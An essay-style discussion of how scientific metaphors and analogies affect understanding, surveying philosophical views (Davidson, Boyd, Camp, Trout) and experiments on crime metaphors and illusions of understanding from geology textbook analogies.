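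Factivists reply that the false part of an idealisation contributes nothing to understanding. For a falling stone, they can say that understanding comes from two truths, that gravity accelerates all bodies equally and that air makes little difference to a stone. This describes a physicist's understanding well but a pupil's less well, because a pupil may never have thought about air and can still use the formula to answer questions about falls she has not seen.

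Another answer to the objection keeps the demand for truth but applies it only to the beliefs a person ends up with, so the sentence that led her to them may be false. This suits Stuart and Wilkenfeld's approach, since they already judge a metaphor mainly by its consequences.

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) is a good test. Genes want nothing, so the title is literally false. But a reader may correctly conclude from it that a gene spreads when it causes more copies of itself to survive, including the copies in relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton had put this into a rule. A gene for helping a relative tends to spread if

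rB > C

where C is what the help costs the helper in offspring, B is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½. If an animal gives up one offspring and a sibling raises three more as a result, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so the gene spreads. "Selfish" genes can therefore produce generous animals. Many other people took the title to mean that there is no altruism, and Veit and Ney report that Dawkins came to regret it for this reason. The words were the same for everyone, so a verdict on the sentence alone cannot separate those who learned something from those who were misled.

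Checking only a person's final beliefs can miss a problem in how they reached them. Biologists may keep asking what a gene "wants" whenever they meet a new behaviour, then translate the answer into literal terms. They have no false belief about genes, but they do reason with a false picture. Dellsén (2019) describes a view he shares with Elgin, that the commitment involved in understanding is a kind of cognitive policy rather than a belief. A biologist could adopt the policy of reasoning as if genes had aims, and drop it where it gives wrong answers. That is probably the most sensible way to treat an explanatory metaphor, though it allows falsehood a larger role than a strict factivist would accept.

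Wilkenfeld's definition requires an accurate representation, but he says that anyone convinced by Elgin can drop the requirement. In an earlier paper, *Muddy understanding* (2017), he argued that accuracy and intelligibility are separate merits of understanding. A phlogiston chemist's understanding could then be highly intelligible but not very accurate.

### Davidson and Boyd

In 1978 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the words in a metaphor have only their literal meanings, and that a metaphor works by making people notice things. "Juliet is the sun" literally means that a girl is a star, which is false, but it makes people notice things about her. He remarked that a bump on the head can also make someone appreciate a fact without expressing that fact. He thought that much of what a metaphor makes people notice could not be put into statements.

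Stuart and Wilkenfeld can agree with Davidson that a metaphor's effects matter most, but they also offer a standard for comparing those effects. A teacher choosing between two metaphors needs such a standard because both may make her pupils notice something. She can ask which one leaves them with a smaller or more accurate set of representations.

This standard does not cover everything Davidson had in mind. Veit and Ney discuss a painting that shows the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, as gods on Mount Olympus. A viewer who already knows everything about the family's power might come to see it differently without gaining any new belief. Her representations would be no more accurate than before, so any understanding she gained would have to come from a change in how she is disposed to think about what she knows.

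The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1979 that some metaphors are part of a scientific theory. Physicists can state their theory of the atom without mentioning the solar system, so comparing the two is only a teaching aid. But psychologists who described thought as information processing had no complete literal account of it, and the computer metaphor gave them the terms in which to look for one. Boyd thought such metaphors useful partly because nobody yet knows exactly how far the likeness goes. He claimed less for metaphor than the "celebratory camp" described in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry* (Camp, 2020), which credits metaphor with unlocking the secrets of the universe.

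Boyd's cases make accuracy harder to judge. A teacher can compare her pupils' beliefs about atoms with the physics textbook, but in 1979 nobody had a finished theory of memory to compare the computer metaphor with. Description length helps here because a psychologist can calculate it without knowing the truth. She needs only the observations, the rule she took from the metaphor and a count of the rule's errors. She can then compare it with rival rules and say which is best so far, though a better one may turn up later.

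### Counting representations

The bit counts for the metaphors' rules in the circuit example were invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure them in a real person. Wilkenfeld notes that the choice of language makes little difference to description length if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters less as the data grow. But people often encounter a metaphor when they have very little data, and the "language" in which they store its rule is whatever they already know.

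Suppose a second student has never thought about how water behaves and needs 800 bits to learn it. With the metaphor, she would need 800 + 50 + 200 = 1,050 bits for the 100 readings, so she would be slightly better off memorising them, which takes 1,000. For 1,000 readings, she would need 800 + 50 + 2,000 = 2,850 bits with the metaphor, against 10,000 to memorise them individually. Many of Gentner and Gentner's participants likewise did not already know how reservoirs behave.

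It is also unclear what counts as one representation. The picture of a circuit as a hilly walk could be a single image or a dozen beliefs about heights and paths. In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) proposes that the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a network of points and links, which a person can compress. One could then count the points and links. This count would at least include relations, but a researcher would still have to find out which graph a person has in her head.

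Whether a metaphor improves a person's understanding also depends on what she needs to know. For Wilkenfeld, the kind of information that is useful depends on the context, though he admits that the boundaries between kinds are vague. A child who asks why vaccines work and a doctor who treats allergies need different information about the immune system. The same army metaphor could improve the child's understanding and hinder the doctor's.

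Even people who ask the same question may take different things from a metaphor. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask*, a study of how people think about science, notes that one metaphor can support several coherent mappings. Anyone who judges metaphors by their effects therefore has to say whose thoughts count, and whether one reader's insight makes up for another's mistake. For Wilkenfeld, understanding does not depend on how a person arrived at her representation, so someone who misreads a bad metaphor and arrives at the right rule by luck does understand. But it would be strange to recommend the metaphor because of her lucky mistake. A teacher choosing a metaphor for a class should care about what it usually leads pupils to think.

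## How a metaphor can make information easier to take in and use

A metaphor can also help a person by disposing her to sort, store and retrieve information differently, even if none of her beliefs change. This is the second kind of improvement that Stuart and Wilkenfeld describe.

Biologists, for example, describe DNA in words borrowed from human communication. As the philosopher Arnon Levy points out in *Information in Biology*, they speak of codes, transcription and translation, and even of editing and proof-reading. Suppose a student has learned the chemistry without this vocabulary. She knows that DNA is a long chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, and that a cell builds a protein by working through a copy of the chain three bases at a time. She also knows that the enzyme that copies DNA removes most of the wrong bases it has just inserted. Her teacher then suggests that she think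 of DNA as a text made up of three-letter words.

She now pays more attention to the order of the bases and the point where the cell starts reading, and less to the sugars and phosphates that hold the chain together. She used to sort mutations by their causes, such as radiation or a copying error, but now she sorts them by what they do to the text. When someone mentions a copying error, she immediately thinks of the enzyme that corrects it, because she expects a copyist to check for mistakes.

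Comparing DNA to text also makes some inferences quicker. In the sentence THE CAT ATE THE RAT, changing the C to a B alters only one word. But if a student deletes the C and regroups the letters in threes, she gets THE ATA TET HER AT, and everything after the deletion is nonsense. She can see that losing one base will often do more harm than swapping one, and that losing three in a row may do less harm than losing one. She could have worked this out from the chemistry, but it would have taken longer and she might never have tried.

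### Camp's frames

Black compared a metaphor to smoked glass with clear lines on it, through which a person sees only the stars that fall on the lines. Camp thinks this is basically right but objects that it explains metaphor with another metaphor. Her own account tries to describe this selective effect in plainer terms.

She starts with what she calls a characterization, the loose and mostly unspoken assumptions that people have about any subject. Stereotypes are the most familiar kind. A frame is a slogan, diagram, cartoon or other device that a person uses to organise these assumptions. Metaphors are frames, and so are pointed details, such as a politician's middle name mentioned to make people think of him in a certain way.

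A frame affects a feature's prominence, which is how readily a person notices and remembers it. Prominence depends partly on how much the feature stands out from its background and partly on how useful it is for classifying things. For example, the shape of a snake's pupils becomes prominent to someone who thinks it indicates whether the snake is venomous.

A frame also affects how central a feature is, meaning how many other features the person connects with it. Camp tests this by asking how much the person's thinking about the subject would change if she stopped believing it had the feature. Before the biology student thought of DNA as text, the point where the cell starts reading was one fact among many to her. Now she would have to reconsider every deletion if she gave up that fact.

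A feature can be prominent without being central. For example, a zoologist may be struck by the white patches on a fox but attribute them to a random mutation. Prominent features tend to make people look for explanations, though, and researchers have linked such loss of pigment to hormonal changes associated with docility. For someone who knows about this link, the white patches are also central.

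Having a frame differs from having a belief. Someone could write down everything the student associates with DNA, rate each item's prominence and draw arrows between connected items. Another student could believe every word of this description and still not think that way. For Camp, a person has the frame only if it shapes their thinking, so that they notice some features sooner and connect them with others. She compares this to the well-known drawing that people can see as either an old woman or a young one. Telling someone that the young woman's necklace is the old woman's mouth may help them see both, but no hint is certain to work.

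People therefore have only partial control over their frames. A stereotype can affect the thinking of someone who rejects it. A physics student may be convinced that Feynman diagrams (line drawings of how particles interact) are useful and still find them laborious. Physicists who are fluent in the diagrams find the subject easier to think about with them.

### Whether ease has value of its own

If a frame adds no facts, it may not add any understanding either. It might only be a convenience. Levy's chapter *Metaphor and scientific explanation* (2020) defines the role of metaphor in science by its relation to understanding. On that approach, easier thinking would matter to science only to the extent that it contributes to understanding. Camp seems to see frames as more than a convenience, since she believes they can have a significant role in inquiry even at its supposed end, when there would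 be no discoveries left for them to prompt. She leaves the defence of this claim to another paper.

The main question is whether quick, well-ordered thinking is part of understanding or only a means to it. Two students might know the same facts about DNA and eventually give the same answers, but one takes a second and the other an hour. If understanding is a grasp that lets a person answer new questions, the faster student probably understands more, because people have limited time and memory, and the slower student will not ask most of the questions that the faster one answers in passing. Someone who thinks ease is only a means to understanding would say that both students understand DNA equally well.

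Making a subject easier to think about has some value, but only when the answers are right. A metaphor that led a student to false conclusions faster would leave her worse off than slow thinking would, because she would have less time to notice the error. She might also mistake the ease for understanding.

### Inferences and details

If metaphors change which connections people find easy to make, an analogy should help them more with questions about implications than with questions about isolated details. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts* (Donnelly and McDaniel, 1993) tested this in four experiments, comparing people who read about a scientific concept in literal terms with people who read about it through an analogy. The literal version might describe a collapsing star spinning faster as it shrinks, while the analogy would compare the star to a skater pulling in her arms.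 Readers then answered multiple-choice questions about the basic details and their implications.

The literal text led to better answers about details, and the analogy led to better answers about implications. Donnelly and McDaniel used text alone in the first experiment and added a video in the second. In the third, they gave the literal readers both text and video but the analogy readers only text. In the fourth, participants read only about the familiar domain, presumably to check how many questions a person could answer just by knowing about skaters.

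In a later study, *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, McDaniel and Donnelly looked for ways to keep an analogy from reducing the number of facts readers learned. Adding schematic pictures made no difference. But when they highlighted the key words in the analogical text, readers learned about as many facts as those who read the literal version. This suggests that the analogy had drawn readers' attention away from the details, since they could learn those details once the key words were highlighted.

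Other studies are less encouraging. *The Use of Analogies in Learning Scientific Concepts in Psychology*, in the *Philippine Journal of Psychology*, called the evidence sparse and inconclusive. It cites a 1987 study by Halpern, in which people who studied concepts through analogies did no better on inference questions than those who studied them literally. It also cites Vosniadou and Schommer, who found in 1988 that analogies did not necessarily lead people to draw more inferences, but did not lead to more mistaken ones either. *Does analogy enhance comprehension of scientific concepts* found that people did better on details than on inferences with or without analogies, but the gap was smaller with analogies. People who also received pictures and an explanation of what an analogy is did best. Analogies probably help with inferences, but not reliably, and a teacher who also wants pupils to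 remember details should mark those details.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The most famous experiments on metaphor and reasoning, reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), tested whether people would respond to crime described as a wild beast or a virus as they would to a literal one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal beast or virus. They wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it. For the virus, they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach better hygiene.

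In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but the statistics were identical. The students then said what Addison should do about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted proposals for more police, more prisons or harsher sentences as enforcement, and proposals to deal with causes such as poverty or poor schools as reform. The later experiments used online participants and varied the task and how the metaphor appeared. The table gives the share of responses that favoured enforcement.

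| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | What participants did | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in several phrases | proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | in one word of the first sentence | proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | nowhere; participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" beforehand | proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | in one word of the first sentence | chose a topic to investigate | 40% | 22% |
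| 5 | in one word of the last sentence | chose a topic to investigate | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, the word "beast" had no effect unless the report applied it to crime, so it probably did not work simply by reminding people of cages. The fourth experiment shows that a frame may affect which information people look for next. Participants could investigate the schools, the economy, the police or the prisons, and those who had read about crime as a beast were more likely to choose the police or the prisons.

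The difference disappeared when the metaphor came last, although it should then have been freshest in people's minds. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor shapes how readers take in what follows it. The report's statement that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, for example, suggests one thing to a reader thinking of a virus and another to a reader thinking of a beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky compare this to an older experiment by Bransford and Johnson, whose participants followed and remembered a vague description of a procedure much better if they knew beforehand that it was about washing clothes.

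Only 3% to 15% of participants, depending on the experiment, named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the crime statistics. This fits Camp's view that people can have a frame without being able to describe it. But Addison's problem has no correct answer, so the results concern how metaphors direct thought, not whether people understood crime any better.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, challenged even that. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", and versions without the other words that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems". Their participants ranked five policies, three of which counted as enforcement. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

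The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, and Steen and colleagues calculated that these had little chance of detecting a small effect. In the fourth, which had 1,026 participants, 53% of those who read about crime as a beast ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read about it as a virus and 56% of those who read about it as a problem. In the two experiments that also asked participants to rank the policies before reading, reading about crime made them favour enforcement more, whatever the metaphor.

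When people rank listed policies instead of proposing their own, the list reminds everyone of schools and jobs, including readers whose frame might have kept these from coming to mind. This could explain why Steen and colleagues found no effect, but it can't be the whole explanation. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) had reported an effect with the same five policies, even among people who could not remember the metaphor. When they repeated their studies in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they reported that metaphors still had an influence, although public opinion about crime had shifted.

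A single word probably has little effect, if any, on which policy people choose from a list. The larger differences of 17 or 18 percentage points in what people proposed unprompted are harder to dismiss, because Steen and colleagues did not repeat that test. These researchers also suggest that metaphors may matter only when readers need them to understand a subject, and most people already have views about crime. A student new to genetics has fewer views to fall back on, so a metaphor could affect her more, but the crime experiments do not test this.

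### The effort of reading a metaphor

Metaphors are said to make thinking easier, yet unfamiliar ones generally take more mental effort to read than literal sentences, according to the review of earlier work in *Normed dataset for novel metaphors, novel similes, literal and anomalous sentences* (Wang, 2022). Wording them as similes can help. Bowdle and Gentner found that people understood new comparisons faster as similes ("Science is like a glacier") than as metaphors ("Science is a glacier").

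The extra effort of understanding a metaphor depends on the context and on how researchers measure it. *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning* (Pissani, Scholman and Demberg, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ortony and colleagues timed people reading sentences such as "the troops marched on", where "troops" meant either soldiers or, metaphorically, a group of boys. People took longer to read the metaphorical version only when the introduction was short. But when Janus and Bever timed just the words "the troops", people read the metaphor more slowly even after a long introduction.

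These findings are about the moment when a person reads the sentence. The ease that Stuart and Wilkenfeld describe comes later, when the person uses the metaphor to think about the subject. Suppose the comparison of DNA to text takes the student twenty seconds longer to work out than a literal description, and then saves her five seconds on each question about mutations. She makes up the lost time after four questions and gains from the fifth. If she never thinks about mutations again, the extra twenty seconds were wasted. Feynman diagrams follow the same pattern, but they take much longer to learn and then help with far more questions.

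Better memory may explain part of the later gain. Audrin and Coppin (2024), in *Food for thought*, showed 121 people common German expressions that use food words metaphorically, such as "This idea is totally banana", along with literal versions such as "This idea is totally dumb". In a surprise test, participants had to fill in the missing words. They remembered 62% of the metaphorical words and 25% of the literal ones.

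However, a person can remember "banana" without remembering anything else about the idea. The metaphorical sentences were also less familiar, which may have made them stand out. A 1983 study by Reynolds and Schwartz is more relevant to explanation. They ended short passages with either a metaphorical sentence or a literal one, and people remembered both the ending and the passage before it better when the ending was a metaphor. This might be a reason for a teacher to finish with a metaphor, whereas the crime experiments suggest starting with one.

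The literal meaning of even a familiar metaphor stays partly active in the reader's mind. In Pissani and colleagues' experiments, people read sentences such as "John is an early bird so he can…" and chose the next word. They chose "attend" more slowly and less often when the alternative was "fly" than when it was "cry". The literal sense of "bird" still affected their choices, even though "early bird" is a familiar term for someone who gets up early. A reader of an explanatory metaphor may likewise have to keep setting aside parts of the source that don't apply.

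### What a frame hides

A frame that makes some features prominent makes others less so. Thibodeau and Boroditsky describe a case that the criminal justice scholar George Kelling used to make this point about policing. A serial rapist attacked eleven girls over fifteen months while the police held information that could have prevented some of the attacks. They kept it secret so that they could set traps for him. In Kelling's view, they saw their job as hunting a criminal and so neglected their duty to protect the community by warning it. Thinking of the job as a hunt made it obvious that they could use the information to set traps, and easy to overlook that they could use it to warn people.

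The text metaphor has a similar drawback in biology. Someone who thinks of DNA as a text will quickly infer that two cells with the same text should do the same things. But a person's nerve cells and liver cells have nearly identical DNA. They differ mainly in which genes they use, which depends partly on the proteins attached to the DNA and on how tightly it is packed. Folding a page doesn't change its meaning, so the metaphor makes packing seem like a matter of storage. A student who wonders why the two cells differ will probably look first for a difference in the sequence.

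She may well have learned about packing and be able to answer a direct question about it. She has trouble only when a question doesn't mention packing and she has to think of it herself.

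## Why a metaphor can produce only the feeling of understanding

A student who finds it easy to think of DNA as a text may take that ease as a sign that she understands genetics. Nobody can observe their own understanding directly. Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people instead infer how well they have learned something from signs, which psychologists call cues. Some cues are much better than others, and according to *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), the best come from trying to use what one has read. A reader who gets stuck trying to explain why lightning strikes learns something about her understanding of lightning that she could not learn from noticing only that the passage was short and enjoyable.

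The poor cues that matter most for metaphors are familiarity, ease of picturing and fluency (the feeling that information is easy to process). People rely on such cues to decide what to believe, as well as to judge what they have learned. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) reports studies in which people more readily believed an idea if they had met it before, or if it appeared in a more legible font.

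A metaphor with a familiar source supplies all of these cues. In *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues quote a geology textbook that compares a spreading continental glacier to honey poured onto a plate. The reader knows honey, follows the sentence without effort and can picture the puddle. The comparison is a good one because honey is too weak to stand in a tall column and spreads under its own weight, as a thick mass of ice does. But the reader gets the same cues even if she never works this out, and she would get them from a bad comparison too. If the book had said that a glacier spreads like a crowd leaving a stadium, she could picture it just as easily, even though a crowd spreads because people want to go home and not because of its weight.

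Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*, found some evidence that familiarity with an analogy's source affects how well people expect to understand its target. They asked 76 students how familiar they were with the everyday things mentioned in 28 analogies from geology textbooks. The students then read a sentence about each geological concept, half of them with the analogy and half without, and rated how much of a short text about the concept they would understand. On a 5-point scale, ratings averaged 3.24 with the analogies and 2.62 without.

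Among the students who saw the analogies, those who knew the everyday things better also expected to understand more geology (a correlation of 0.53). Among the others, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. With fewer than 40 students in each group, the difference between the two correlations could also be chance. Some textbook analogies use things that students don't know well. Most of the students gave adding ballast to a submarine the lowest possible rating for familiarity.

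### The illusion of explanatory depth

The source may also be something the reader only thinks she understands. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people greatly overrate their understanding of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
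2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question about each item that required knowing its mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, and lower still after the question about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, and it was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, so it was not just general overconfidence.

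People may overrate their understanding of devices because they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, someone who can operate a zipper might rate their understanding of zippers highly.

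Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that the vague wording of the first question caused much of the illusion. They tested 83 students on a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students rated their understanding in general, as in the original study, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. The second group's ratings fell much less afterwards. So when people are asked specifically about physical workings, they can probably judge the limits of their understanding better than the original experiments suggest.

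Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also asked some of the students to compare each device with similar things before explaining it. They hoped this would improve the explanations, but these remained shallow, and the fall in ratings was larger, at least for the zipper. They call this a larger illusion. However, the students made their first ratings before the comparison, so the comparison can't have inflated them. It seems more likely that comparing a zipper with something like a row of buttons made the students notice how little they knew about zippers.

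Rozenblit and Keil also found that people were more overconfident about how well they understood devices with visible parts. Many analogies draw on things with visible parts. For example, the Earth's crust rises as rock wears away from the top, much as a boat rises when workers unload its cargo. A reader can watch the boat rise, but the crust takes thousands of years. If she is already overconfident about why boats float, she may become overconfident about the crust as well.

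### Geology with and without analogies

Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, tested whether this happens with real textbook analogies. They measured judgments of understanding, which are people's ratings of how well they have understood something or expect to understand it.

In one experiment, 61 students who had never taken a college geology course read 37 statements of one or two sentences. One statement was that magma rises because it is less dense than solid rock. Half of the students also read that oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing in the same way. The students rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to understand a short text about each concept. The average was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without, and none of the 37 concepts got a lower average with its analogy. Ratings were higher even though the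 analogies made the statements about nine words longer and harder to read, and students otherwise rated longer and harder statements lower.

These ratings do not prove an illusion of understanding, because the students took no test. The students were also predicting how well they would understand a text they had not seen, and someone who has just learned that magma rises like oil has some reason to expect the text to be easier to understand.

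The second experiment tested whether they would have been right. Another 54 students read six textbook passages of about 1,000 words each, on topics such as glaciers and earthquakes. The passages contained the same 37 statements, and again only half of the students saw the analogies. After each passage, the students predicted how many of five questions about it they would get right. They later answered the questions, which were multiple-choice, required inferences about the geology, and never mentioned the analogies.

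Griffin and colleagues could then calculate overconfidence:

overconfidence = judgment − score

On average, the students overestimated by 1.19 how many of five questions they would answer correctly, or by about 24 percentage points. The analogies had no overall effect on their estimates or scores, and therefore none on their overconfidence.

The analogies may have done harm on two topics. Students who read about weathering or mountain uplift with analogies scored lower than those who read without them, though both differences were borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.06). For weathering, overconfidence was 1.07 with analogies and 0.23 without. That difference was statistically significant on its own, but with six topics, at least one such difference will turn up by chance about a quarter of the time.

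The second experiment removes much of the worry raised by the first, at least for students who read the whole passage. The 37 statements made up only about a quarter of the sentences, and the rest gave students plenty of other evidence about how well they were following the text. The extra length may also have lowered their judgments enough to hide a small increase from the analogies. With about 27 students in each group, Griffin and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect.

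The analogies did not improve scores either, so the students in the first experiment were probably wrong to expect to understand more. That mistake matters for people who read only the key sentences. As Griffin and colleagues point out, students often skim their textbooks, and a student who feels she already understands magma may skip the passage that would have shown her otherwise. Outside the classroom, many people hear or read only a one-sentence metaphor, such as that ChatGPT is a blurry JPEG, with no passage after it. They are more like the students in the first experiment than those in the second.

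The general overconfidence in the second experiment also gives reason to doubt Rozenblit and Keil's interpretation of their last step. Their participants' ratings went back up after they read an expert's explanation, sometimes higher than at the start, and Rozenblit and Keil took this to show that people had understood what they read. Griffin and colleagues doubt it because their own students greatly overestimated how well they understood expert explanations. The participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study may simply have noticed that the expert's explanation was longer than theirs. If so, trying to explain a device removes the illusion only until someone offers a convincing explanation.

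### Knowing which topics one has understood

Overconfidence shows whether a person's judgments are too high overall, but not whether she knows which topics she has understood best. Psychologists measure this with relative accuracy, the correlation between one person's judgments and her scores across several topics. If j is her judgment on a topic, s is her score, and j̄ and s̄ are her averages, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

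r = Σ(j − j̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(j − j̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

It runs from −1 to 1. Take two invented students who read about five topics and answer five questions on each:

| Topic | Ana's judgment | Ana's score | Beth's judgment | Beth's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lightning | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| vision | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| weather | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| circulation | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| atoms | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

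Ana is overconfident by 1 on every topic, but her relative accuracy is perfect (r = 1), so she knows she should study atoms again. Beth's average judgment and average score are both 3, so her overconfidence is zero. But for lightning, her judgment is one above her average and her score is one below. The reverse is true for circulation. The top of the formula is −1 − 1 = −2 and the bottom is √(2 × 2) = 2, which gives r = −1. She will probably study circulation again when she should be studying lightning.

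Students' judgments of how well they understand different texts only weakly predict how well they do on tests of those texts. The correlation, called relative accuracy, is typically about 0.27, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wiley and colleagues tested how analogies affect relative accuracy, using passages that compared, for example, the eye to a camera and the circulation of the blood to a city's plumbing. Unlike most textbooks, the passages explained in fairly close detail how the two things were alike. Readers judged their understanding of each passage, took a test, and then said what they had based their judgments on. Nearly two-thirds had used poor cues, such as their interest in the topic or their memory for details, rather than good ones, such as whether they could explain the main ideas.

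The table gives average relative accuracy in the first two experiments, which had 83 and 98 participants.

| Cues readers used | Experiment 1, no analogies | Experiment 1, analogies | Experiment 2, no analogies | Experiment 2, analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| good | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The cues readers used to judge their understanding hardly mattered when the texts had no analogies. Once analogies were added, readers who used poor cues did slightly worse on the topics they felt they understood best, while those who used good cues showed no harm. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, even though Wiley and colleagues had improved the analogies, which now raised the average score from about 2.2 to 2.6 out of five. So an analogy can help people understand a subject and still make them worse at judging what they have understood.

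The analogies did not raise readers' average confidence, but they seem to have shifted it from one topic to another. A photographer might feel surer of the passage about the eye than the one about circulation because she knows cameras but not plumbing, regardless of how much she learned from either passage.

But readers had chosen their own cues and reported them only after the tests, so those who used good cues may have differed in some other way. For the third experiment, Wiley and colleagues told 50 students to ask themselves whether they could explain each process, and another 50 to consider how easy, interesting or memorable the text was. Measured by Pearson correlation, relative accuracy was 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second, a significant difference. Measured by gamma, which considers only whether each pair of topics is in the right order, it was 0.18 and 0.07, a difference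 that could be due to chance. All 100 students also read analogies, so the experiment can't show whether good cues help more when analogies are present.

### Analogies without a mapping

Most textbooks give readers little help in working out how an analogy applies. Griffin and colleagues cite an analysis by Poe and colleagues (2024) of 874 analogies in widely used geoscience textbooks and online teaching materials. In 81% of them, the writer did not explain how features of the everyday thing correspond to features of the geological process, and usually said only that the two were alike.

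Two posters from 2026 suggest that such bare analogies are worse than the 2025 experiments implied. *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, presented in April, reports that simple analogies harmed both comprehension and the accuracy of self-assessed understanding among undergraduates in an introductory geoscience lab. In the other poster, Wiley and colleagues used passages of about 1,000 words on the same six topics as the 2025 study. They report that simple analogies inflated readers' judgments of their own understanding without improving it.

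The second poster conflicts with the 2025 result that analogies in full passages left judgments unchanged. Conference posters usually get less scrutiny than journal articles, so it is too early to say which result will hold up. But none of the studies found that simple analogies improved understanding itself overall.

Wiley and colleagues also explained the analogies in more detail. For the glacier, they spelled out why poured honey spreads into a wide, thin layer. Explanations like this, together with images, improved both readers' understanding and their ability to judge it. This fits the theory that poor cues cause the problem. Following the explanation of why honey spreads can help a reader notice that she doesn't see why ice should do the same. If she is told only that ice is like honey, she has no such explanation to check her understanding against.

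### Whether the feeling is evidence

Psychologists study how accurate a particular reader's sense of understanding is. The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued more generally that this feeling is no evidence that an explanation is good. Alchemists presumably had it, and so must the ancient physician Galen when he diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile. Ptolemy thought it pointless to look for the causes of falling once it was clear to him that the Earth was at the centre of the universe. Copernicus was right that it was not, but feeling equally sure did not make him right.

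People can also learn without feeling that they understand. In one set of experiments, participants listened to lists of words over several days and later recognised the words faster when the same speakers said them. They had learned the details of the voices without knowing it. Trout counts this as a form of understanding, but someone who thinks understanding requires grasping how parts depend on one another might not.

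Trout attributes much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. In a classic study of hindsight, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When three to six months had passed, 84% showed hindsight bias. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things they believed had not.

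It is also easy to fit a metaphor to a result one already knows. Suppose a student thinks of electric current as water. If a teacher tells him, wrongly, that adding a second resistor in parallel reduces the current, he may find this obvious because he pictures a second obstacle. If the teacher says, correctly, that it increases the current, he may find that obvious too, because he pictures a second way through. In either case he feels that the metaphor has explained the result, but he could not have used it to predict which result to expect. Trout describes a similar trick to play on friends who claim that a psychological finding was obvious all along. One tells them the opposite of the finding, waits for them to explain it, and then reveals the truth.

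Trout cites a study of overconfidence by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people judged which causes of death were more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

These figures show that people were far too confident, but also that they were right more often when they were surer. Trout claims that the sense of understanding is not even positively correlated with good explanation, and judgments about causes of death can't establish that. His case is stronger if it is about how much weight the feeling deserves. A feeling that is right 73% of the time can be useful, but it is a poor reason to stop testing a theory.

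Scientists have the same weakness. Researchers have found overconfidence in physicists, economists and demographers reasoning about their own fields, and people who study neural networks have produced convincing pictures of the insides of untrained networks. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same illusion as Keil's participants. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists can deal with this by treating every explanation as provisional. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and plans before they see the results. This directly counters hindsight, since a student who wrote down what the water analogy predicts before hearing the answer could not later claim to have known it all along.

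### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

Trout suspected that the feeling also acts as a stopping rule, because people who feel they understand something no longer look for other explanations. Nguyen develops this idea and argues that people use the feeling, which he calls a sense of clarity, as a signal that they have thought enough about a subject for now.

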